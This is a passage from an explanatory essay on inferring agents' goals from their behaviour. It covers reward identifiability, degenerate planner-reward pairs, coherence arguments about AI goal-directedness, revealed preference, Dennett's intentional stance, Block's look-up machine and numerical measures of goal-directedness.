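Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that such ambiguity matters only for some purposes. If two reward functions have the same best policies wherever someone intends to use them, the observer can pick either one. A person who wants to help the woman get to the station can use any of the reward functions above. In the maze, confusing the two rewards is harmless as long as nobody moves a wall.

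### When the planner is unknown too

All these results assume that the observer knows how well the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. In the poker game, Alice's planner would include her beliefs about Bob's cards. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

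For any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π when given *R*. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given, including *R*.

A woman who walks to the station every morning may want to catch a train or, if her planner (the process that turns her goals into actions) is odd enough, to see the station burn down. With this planner, her goal has no effect on what she does, because she would follow the same policy whatever she wanted.

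Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy. They use a "greedy" planner *p*ᵍ, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward *R*π, which is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. A minus sign before a planner means that the planner treats every reward as its negative, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The last row of the table reverses whatever pair *p* and *R* a sensible observer would choose, and is not degenerate.

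| Planner and reward | What they imply about the woman |
|---|---|
| Always follow π; reward 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows her routine |
| *p*ᵍ and *R*π | At each moment she wants to do exactly what she does |
| −*p*ᵍ and −*R*π | At each moment she wants to do anything else, and always picks the worst option |
| −*p* and −*R* | She wants to miss the train, and is as bad at missing it as a normal person is good at catching it |

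The reversed pair fits because the two minus signs cancel. Applying −*p* to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is π.

This matters to anyone who wants to help a person but knows only that person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a cautious course of action isn't safe, because anything the helper does is at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome under some reward function that fits the policy.

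### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer simple hypotheses when they have too many to choose from. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By that measure, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, even though the pairs in the table look contrived.

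A program that produces any pair fitting the policy can also produce the policy, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy also needs only a short extra instruction to produce each degenerate pair. If the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each extra instruction takes 100 bits, every fitting pair takes at least 999,900 bits and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100.

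The usual way of weighing programs halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so even 10 bits count for about 1,000 to 1. But a gap of up to 200 bits is still poor evidence about the woman, because program lengths also depend on the programming language, and two reasonable languages can easily differ by that much. A language with a built-in instruction for finding the smallest number in a list, and none for the largest, would favour the planner that always picks the worst option.

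Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. To say how far a person falls short of what she wants, one has to say which of her habits are biases and how strong each is. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. With a sensible planner, this has to be a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate has to be good sense. One can't tell the two apart from the policy alone, and people disagree about which behaviours are mistakes.

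This argument is weaker than the rest. The shortest program that produces an output can contain information the output lacks. If the woman's behaviour comes from something like goals and planning, a program that simulates them might be the shortest program for her policy, and the degenerate pairs, which have to include such a program, would be slightly longer. A similar construction would give physics a degenerate theory whose only law is that whatever has been observed happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics. But this objection doesn't help with the reversed pair, which is the sensible pair with two signs changed and is therefore about as complex, however simple the sensible pair turns out to be.

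Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer has to add a "normative assumption", an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. If the woman runs for the train, misses it and swears, an observer naturally assumes that she wanted to catch it. Her swearing is part of her policy, like everything else she does, and it is a sign of failure only given that assumption. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. Armstrong argues in *normative assumptions need not be complex* that quite a simple one can be enough to pick out a reasonable reward.

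### Whether any planner will do

The proof allows the planner to be any function, even one that ignores its reward. Nobody thinks people ignore their rewards, so we should ask what evidence could restrict the planner.

One method is to watch people in tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that estimated a person's driving skill using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad. The observer can then use the estimated planner to infer the same person's rewards in other tasks. This excludes the planner in the reversed pair, which would steer into obstacles when rewarded for avoiding them. But the experimenter has to assume that the driver wants to avoid obstacles and plans in much the same way across tasks. Someone who enjoyed near misses would be mistaken for a bad driver. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement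 Learning* (2024) mentions a study that learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

Another restriction comes from asking what goes on inside the agent. Attributing the planner that ignores its reward to the woman makes a causal claim, that she would walk to the station just the same if she had some other goal. The devaluation experiments with rats can't refute this kind of claim, because a rat's complete policy already includes how much it presses after an illness has put it off the food, and a degenerate pair built from that policy fits the result too. To refute the claim, an experimenter would have to change what the rat wants without relying on a situation that the policy covers, or look at how its brain produces the pressing, as the researchers who damaged parts of the cortex did.

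So Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about an observer who knows everything an agent would do but nothing about how it comes to do it. It doesn't show that there is no fact about what the agent wants. The missing assumptions also aren't all normative in the ordinary sense. Whether the woman is walking partly because of a train is a question about her mind. But whether it is a mistake for her to pay more because of a number she has just seen may partly be a question about how she ought to choose.

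### The twitching robot

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the idea of a tailor-made reward in a dispute about what advanced AI systems will be like. The dispute began with "coherence arguments", according to which an agent whose preferences can't be represented by a utility function will lose things it values.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If it has an apple, it will pay a little to swap it for a quince, then pay again to swap the quince for a pear, and again to swap the pear for an apple. It then has the apple it started with and less money. Some writers reasoned that a very intelligent system would not let this happen, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue some goal with dangerous efficiency.

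Shah objected to the last step. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So an agent can maximise a utility function without having a goal.

A robot that only twitches, because its motors are connected to a random number generator, shows why he accepts the first premise. Suppose it runs for ten steps, and a utility function gives 1 point for each step on which the robot makes the twitch it in fact makes after that exact history, and 0 for each step on which it does anything else. The robot scores 10, and no other behaviour could score more than 9. The same construction works for a stone. It is also the construction used for the greedy planner and the reward *R*π, with histories in place of situations.

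The same defence is available to the agent with the fruit, which may have wanted exactly that series of swaps. People pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, and we don't consider them inconsistent.

Shah doesn't define "goal-directed" precisely, so the premise that not all behaviour is goal-directed relies on an intuition about what goals are. The intuition is strong in this case. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would look after its battery, while this one twitches until the battery dies. When it stops, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that favoured stopping at that moment. If that counts as a goal the robot had all along, then everything has a goal, and learning that a system has one gives no reason to expect it to be dangerous or to behave in any other particular way.

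The argument is valid, and its conclusion is fairly modest. Shah argues that the mathematics of utility can't show that advanced AI systems will have goals without a further premise about how the systems come about. He doesn't deny that they will have goals, and people may well build them to pursue some.

### A description or a cause

One of Grace's two replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) is that evidence can be relevant without ruling out any behaviour. A utility maximiser could behave in any way, but that doesn't make every behaviour equally likely.

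Her other reply is that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. An observer can invent a utility function that these three choices maximise. But if the program in fact likes memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

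Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other drive. Both cars are standing still, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off.

Grace thinks that agents which remove such conflicts will usually end up more goal-directed, because they stop working against themselves. She acknowledges that this is a guess, and she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had a very long time to become consistent and have not managed it. According to AI Impacts, an agent will change only if it notices the conflict, loses enough by it to care, and can alter its own preferences. The twitching robot doesn't meet these conditions, because it has no preferences that could conflict. Shah and Grace largely agreed on this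 in the discussion that followed her essay. The pressure that coherence arguments describe may strengthen an agent's weak goals, but it doesn't give goals to an agent that has none.

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah in a different way. He accepts that the robot maximises a utility function but points out that nobody would use that function to predict it. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot as well as one that models the whole world and works out which twitch scores highest, and it is much shorter. On his view, a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. Some measures of goal-directedness make this idea precise by giving no credit for trivial goals.

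The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, thinks she identifies the right distinction but does not explain it. An observer can define a utility function entirely from behaviour, in which case every agent has one. Or utility can be something inside the agent that helps produce its behaviour, but then someone has to say what it is. Grace suggests in a footnote that a preference tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo regards this as a return to the behavioural definition.

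Ngo compares utility with health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one can prove theorems about how useful it is to have more of them. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Another commenter replied that doctors could still use such points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, and said that economists use utility in much the same way. He objects to treating a convenient summary of behaviour as if it were part of the mechanism that produces it.

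The robot's utility function can't have caused its twitches, because somebody worked it out from them afterwards. The shopkeeper, however, wanted a profit before he named his price, and that wish may have been why he named it. The two cases differ even though, as Ngo rightly says, nobody has a good general account of such inner causes.

### When purchases can contradict a utility function

It can still be a real claim that an agent maximises utility, if the observer may not tailor the utility function to the behaviour. Economists prevent this tailoring by limiting what utility can depend on. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed working from a consumer's purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much. Economists call this revealed preference.

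Assume that a shopper's utility depends only on how much fruit she takes home, and that she always likes more fruit better than less. She goes shopping in two different weeks:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | She pays | The other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

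In week 1 she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for $8 and spent the other $2 on more fruit. She bought 2 apples and 4 pears instead, so she must strictly prefer that basket. In week 2 she could have bought 2 apples and 4 pears for $8, again with $2 left for more fruit, but she chose 4 apples and 2 pears, so she must strictly prefer that basket. These preferences contradict each other, so no utility function of the permitted kind fits what she did.

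In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. They can be longer than two steps. A shopper might buy basket A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when A would have cost less than she spent. If a finite list of purchases contains no such circle, then some utility function that always increases with more goods fits all of them. Afriat's test is to look for a number *U* for each purchase, and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every two purchases *s* and *t*

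*U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of basket *t* at those prices).

*U* is the utility of the basket, and λ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper at the time. In the example, the conditions are *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 2λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

If she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite weeks, she would have passed. Each basket would have cost $8 in the week she bought it, when the other cost $10. If she had only $8 to spend each week, she couldn't have afforded the other basket in either week, so she would have revealed no preference between them.

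Passing the test is weak evidence of maximising when there are so few purchases. Suppose a shopper has $10 each week and divides it between apples and pears at random, with every division equally likely. She can afford her week 1 basket in week 2 only if she spent no more than a third of her week 1 money on apples, the cheaper fruit that week. Likewise, she could have afforded her week 2 basket in week 1 only if she spent no more than a third of her week 2 money on pears. She contradicts herself only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so somebody who chooses at random will look like a maximiser eight times out of nine. Passing by luck is much harder with a longer list of purchases at varied prices.

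The test can rule out purchases only because of the two assumptions. Without the assumption that more is better, any purchases fit a shopper who is indifferent to everything, just as any policy fits a constant reward. And if utility may depend on the date, the shopper in the table may have liked pears in week 1 and apples in week 2. Sometimes there is a good reason for such a change, such as a guest who loves pears. But a theory that allowed it for every shopper and every week would also fit the robot.

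A shopper who fails the test may have changed her tastes, or she may have misread a label. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating every result as intended. A person who misses a goal she could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen doubted that a person's choices reveal what she is after, even if they are perfectly consistent. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he complained that if economists define a person's preferences as whatever her choices fit, she will appear to serve her own interests in everything she does, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. He distinguished two ways of caring about others, which he called sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, you may try to stop it out of sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel worse,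 but you think it is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, that is commitment. The two can lead to the same choice. A person who acts from commitment may even choose something that she expects to leave her worse off, so her choice doesn't show what would be good for her.

Sen later argued that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without some idea of the motive. In a 1993 paper, he described a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. By the usual rules this is inconsistent, since adding a second apple shouldn't make her prefer the first one to nothing. Yet in both cases she wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one. An observer can restore consistency by counting "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking one of two apples", but only an observer who already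 suspects that she is being polite would think to describe her options that way.

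## Predicting behaviour by a goal, and having that goal

An observer who thinks the dinner guest is being polite can predict when she will take an apple by asking what it would make sense for someone with her aims and beliefs to do. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) calls this method the intentional stance. He holds that if it predicts somebody's behaviour well enough, that person's beliefs and desires are real enough to be called beliefs and desires. Other philosophers think that a goal has to be something inside the agent that helps to cause its behaviour, and that successful prediction is only evidence that the agent has the goal.

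### The intentional stance

The intentional stance is one of three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you predict it from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you predict it from what the thing is for, assuming it isn't broken, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. If you throw a brick at a man who sees it coming, you can expect him to duck. In principle you could predict the same thing from physics, but nobody can trace the light from the brick to his eye and then the signals through his nerves.

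An observer can take the intentional stance towards anything. For example, one could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replies that the intentional stance adds nothing here to what the physical stance already gives, and that one successful prediction counts for very little. With a person, an observer can keep making new predictions, and most of them come true.

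### When a pattern is real

Dennett makes the idea more exact with an example from data compression. A printer prints five black bars, separated by white gaps, on a grid of ten rows of ninety dots. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another description gives the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and lists the dots that the printer got wrong. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient list takes about 73 bits. If one in four is wrong, it takes about 730, and if half are wrong it takes 900, so knowing about the bars saves nothing. On his definition, data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

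He then applies this to a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each either on or off, in which one fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of these cells. A machine that contains such a computer and can also copy itself would need about 10 trillion cells, by one estimate. Suppose the computer plays chess against itself. One could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at every step. Somebody who realised that the computer was playing chess could instead look for white's best move and expect it to appear. This takes vastly less work but is occasionally wrong, since the program may play badly. By the compression test, the computer really is trying to achieve checkmate.

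The same behaviour can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and each predicts her behaviour far better than chance. They agree about most things, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks that both interpretations could continue to predict her equally well, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the true account of her mind. This is hard to accept in Ella's case, because her friends would surely think that she either had been planning to kill herself or had not.

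The compression test may also be too easy to pass. A long enough dictionary could translate the bubbles in a glass of beer into games of chess, but the dictionary itself would contain all the chess. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test that seems to exclude such cases. A physical system would have a pattern, in the full sense, only if a short program could translate the system's states into that pattern.

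### Goals as inner causes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a stronger realist about beliefs and desires. He thought that they are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought, and that ordinary talk about people's aims works because it tracks these structures, though imperfectly.

Dennett replies that the same visible pattern can come from different processes. He made some of his pictures by printing clean bars and then adding errors. He made others without any clean bars, by scattering dots more thickly in some places and then repeatedly recolouring small groups to match the majority until something like bars appeared. Likewise, a person's behaviour might show a tidy pattern of aims even if nothing equally tidy exists in the brain.

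Dennett holds that beliefs and desires still help to explain behaviour. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it, and changing what the sign means would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. Dennett counts this as finding a cause, because varying one thing reliably changes another. He and Fodor therefore agree that people's wish for a free lunch helps to explain the crowd, but they disagree about whether the wish has to be a distinct item in each person's head.

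### The look-up machine

The two views conflict over a machine that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. A judge types remarks to it for an hour, and it types replies. Its programmers have listed every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might use the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. It replies sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

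He compares it with a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other.

Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a hundred of them fit in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. He accepts that Martians with mental machinery very different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour rule intelligence out.

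Suppose the machine imitates an Aunt Bertha who is always trying to get people to eat. Whatever the judge types, it brings the conversation back to lunch, and if he says he has eaten, it recommends cake. An observer who attributes to the machine the goal of feeding the judge will predict its replies fairly well, with far less effort than reading the tapes would take. By the compression test, the goal is real, but a realist about inner causes will say that nothing in the machine wants the judge to eat.

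One can defend the realist's answer by comparing what it would take to change Aunt Bertha's replies with what it would take to change the machine's. If the real Aunt Bertha lost interest in feeding people, that one change would alter her replies to thousands of different remarks. To get the same result from the machine, somebody would have to rewrite the taped conversations one by one, because no single part of the machine affects more than a few replies.

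Dennett replied to Block that storing answers in advance is one of the most intelligent things an agent can do. A ship's navigator who looks up a position in a book of tables is showing foresight. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing answers to remarks that somebody might make, the jokes would still have been his. A machine that stores good replies is therefore a sign of an intelligent agent's work, even if that work ended long ago and nobody knows who did it. Dennett grants that such a machine could logically come about by accident, but he thinks that in the actual world only a thinking agent will ever pass a conversational test of this kind.

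This reply works well for intelligence but less well for goals. When Wilde uses a stored joke, he wants to amuse the company, as he did when he composed it. The programmers want to produce a convincing Aunt Bertha, not to feed the judge. If anyone has the goal of feeding him, it is the aunt they are imitating, and she may never have heard of him.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* opposes Block on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine would not be an example of intelligent behaviour produced by the wrong inner processes.

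The size of the machine also matters more than Block's argument allows. An agent with a brain of ordinary size can't store a separate answer for every situation, so it has to work out many responses from a much smaller number of internal states. A goal is an obvious candidate for one of these states. So in practice, an observer who can predict an agent's behaviour in many new situations by attributing a goal to it has good evidence of an inner cause, although being predictable in this way is not the same as having such a cause.

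### Predicting the outcome and predicting the steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, has pointed out that when you play chess against a much stronger player, you can predict with some confidence that you will lose, even though you can't predict your opponent's moves. If you could predict them, you would be able to play that well yourself.

Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves in chess. If a player has 30 legal moves each turn, that leaves three per turn, or 3⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹) possible sequences over 40 turns. Although an observer has almost no chance of predicting the exact sequence, they have very little doubt about how the game will end.

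The neighbour's timetable gives the steps of the woman's walk, but it fails when the station is closed. Someone who knows that she wants a train can then predict that she will probably end up at the next station, though not which streets she will take.

An observer can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps to it, even when no goal is involved. For example, we can predict that a marble will settle at the bottom of a bowl without knowing its path, and simple physics gives this prediction as easily as assuming that the marble wants to be there. To predict an outcome from a goal, an observer also needs some idea of the agent's ability, because a beginner playing a grandmaster wants to win but will lose. A fair measure of goal-directedness therefore has to allow for agents that pursue their goals badly.

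### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on the intentional stance. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict behaviour by attributing a goal than by pure chance. In the paper's main example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

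The observer first writes the suspected goal as a utility function, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to say how a mouse with that goal would behave. This depends on how good it is at getting cheese, so the observer considers every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level, the observer takes the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each option. To find the policy with the most entropy for a given average utility, take the expression

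−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + β Σ *p*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + λ Σ *p*ᵢ,

in which β and λ are multipliers that hold the average utility and the total probability fixed. Setting its derivative with respect to each *p*ᵢ to zero gives

−log *p*ᵢ − 1 + β*U*ᵢ + λ = 0,

so *p*ᵢ is proportional to e^(β*U*ᵢ). This is the rule for imperfect choices from the inverse planning model, and β again sets how reliable the mouse is, with β = 0 meaning that it chooses at random. In this example, the probability of going to the cheese is

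*q* = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β)).

The observer then looks for the β that best predicts the actual mouse. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is

0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*).

The score is highest when *q* = 0.8, which means β = log 2. With natural logarithms, it is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Finally, the observer subtracts the score for tossing a coin, which is log ½ ≈ −0.69. The result is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and scores 0, so its goal-directedness is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

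For a policy π that makes several decisions, the measure adds up the same difference over all of them:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)) ].

Here *d* is a decision, *s* is what the agent knows when making it, *n* is the number of options, and π_β is the most random policy for that β. E_π is the average over what the agent actually does. When decisions have later consequences, π_β also takes them into account.

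A mouse that gets it right four times out of five scores only 28% of the maximum because the score measures evidence, and one run of such a mouse is weak evidence. On average, one run multiplies the odds that the mouse is after cheese, rather than wandering at random, by e^0.19, or about 1.2. Ten runs multiply the odds by about 7, while ten runs of a perfect mouse multiply them by 1,024. Larger problems allow higher scores. If a goal narrowed 30 chess moves to three equally likely ones, it would score log 10, or about 2.3, on every move, even though the observer still couldn't tell which of the three to expect.

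Multiplying the utility function by 10 doesn't change the measured goal-directedness, because the best-fitting β is then a tenth as large. MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure to have this property. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utility of cheese would make a mouse that always gets the cheese seem more goal-directed.

### Avoiding a goal, and goals that fit anything

The multiplier β can also be negative. For a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.2, the fitted β is −log 2 and the score is again 0.19. A mouse that never goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

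The measure records how unlikely the behaviour would be by accident, and a mouse can't avoid the cheese every time by luck any more than it can find it every time. The measure does not record whether the mouse is seeking cheese or fleeing from it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an observer could add a minus sign whenever the agent does worse than chance. That would label the two mice correctly if the second dislikes cheese. It would not help with a mouse that loved cheese but always chose wrongly, which is the same problem as the reversed pair of planner and reward.

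If the observer doesn't know what the goal might be, the measure is the highest score achieved by any utility function in some chosen class. The result then depends heavily on which functions the class contains. The table compares a utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets cheese with one that depends only on which way it moves.

| What the mouse does | Score for cheese | Score for direction |
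|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Never goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

The last mouse ignores the cheese, but it is as goal-directed as possible if its goal can be to go left. If the utility function can depend on both where the cheese is and which way the mouse goes, every mouse with a fixed rule scores 0.69, for the same reason that some utility function fits the twitching robot perfectly.

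MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer decide beforehand what the goal may be about, excluding the agent's own actions. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. In a world as small as the mouse's, the observer would also have to exclude the mouse's final position, since that follows directly from how it moves. But an observer who restricts the possible goals can miss one that the agent has. If the last mouse goes left because the left side is warmer, it has a goal, but an observer who tests only for goals about cheese will give it a score of zero.

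Even a sensible class of utility functions can yield a goal that the designers did not have in mind. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, rewarded a program for reaching any of one to four goal squares, and worked out the best policy for each number of squares. As they added squares, the policy's score for its actual reward fell, because more of the possible policies would have earned a high reward. When they instead searched the class for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal they had chosen it for.

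Similarly, the measure does not reliably distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. Suppose the woman's walk affects whether she gets to work only by affecting whether she catches the train. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in a case like this her score for catching the train must be at least as high as her score for getting to work. An observer who went by the higher score could easily mistake catching the train for her final goal.

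Another limitation is that the score depends on the circumstances in which the observer measures it. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that goes left out of habit gets the full 0.69 for cheese, the same as a mouse that is looking for it. Moving the cheese would show the difference, but the measure compares the goal only with random behaviour. It doesn't test whether "always goes left" would predict the mouse just as well.

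### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a simple rule predicts a system's behaviour as well as a goal does. They call a system a device if it is best described by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if it is best described by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows that particular curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heats when the room is too cold" and "wants the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

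Their test uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts with even odds and works out how probable the observed actions are if the system is a device, averaged over many possible devices, and if it is an agent, averaged over many possible goals. The probability that it is an agent is then

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) ÷ [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Treated as an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and may make mistakes. The numbers in the table are the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so the better explanation has the lower number.

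| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The third row favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. In the fourth, the triangle wasted a lot of time but still counts as an agent, because a device would hardly ever have reached such an awkward place. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents changing their minds, and then it looked like an agent.

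The last row gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device. But treating all options as equally likely on each of the 100 moves would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. The test only shows which of the two explanations predicts the moves better, even when both predict them poorly.

The second row also depends on which goals are on the list. If the observer had included the goal of keeping away from walls, the triangle might have done better as an agent. Orseau and colleagues gave the four balloons equal weight, so in the experiments they excluded contrived goals just by not listing them.

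Their general theory relies on simplicity instead. It includes every device and every goal that a computer program can describe, again halving the weight for each extra bit. A goal invented to fit every twitch therefore gets little weight, because its description is about as long as a description of the twitches themselves.

However, the devices now include programs that plan. One of them works out the best way to reach the station and goes there, and describing the woman as that device takes only a little longer than describing her as an agent who wants to reach the station. The difference is the length of a planning program, so the odds in favour of an agent cannot rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices that need a lot of computing time. But this penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything may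 then look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They give no independent reason for choosing one size of penalty over another.

Neither test would satisfy someone who thinks goals are real inner causes of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues discuss a part of the Go program AlphaGo that turns each position directly into a move and plays well without looking ahead. They point out that describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By that reasoning, Block's machine is also an agent, because its tapes are far longer than a description of Aunt Bertha.

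### Whether there can be an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because people can describe goals as coarsely or as finely as they like. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, or it may only want to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. They ask whether the legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. An observer who describes a goal by a list of conditions can always add another condition to get a different goal, and the mouse's behaviour may fit both.

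Their other main reason concerns interacting agents. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese and compete for it. If the first sees the second walking away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the second expects the first to do, which depends on what the second thinks the first expects. The diagrams behind the maximum entropy measure can't contain such loops. Game theorists have ways of dealing with them, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

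Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a system fits a particular model, not an underlying property of the system. They accept that scores can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

The second reason seems to be about difficulty rather than objectivity. The best move in most chess positions is also too hard to compute, but it still exists. An observer who knows how the second mouse actually behaves can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate a score, although the score may change when the second mouse changes its tactics.

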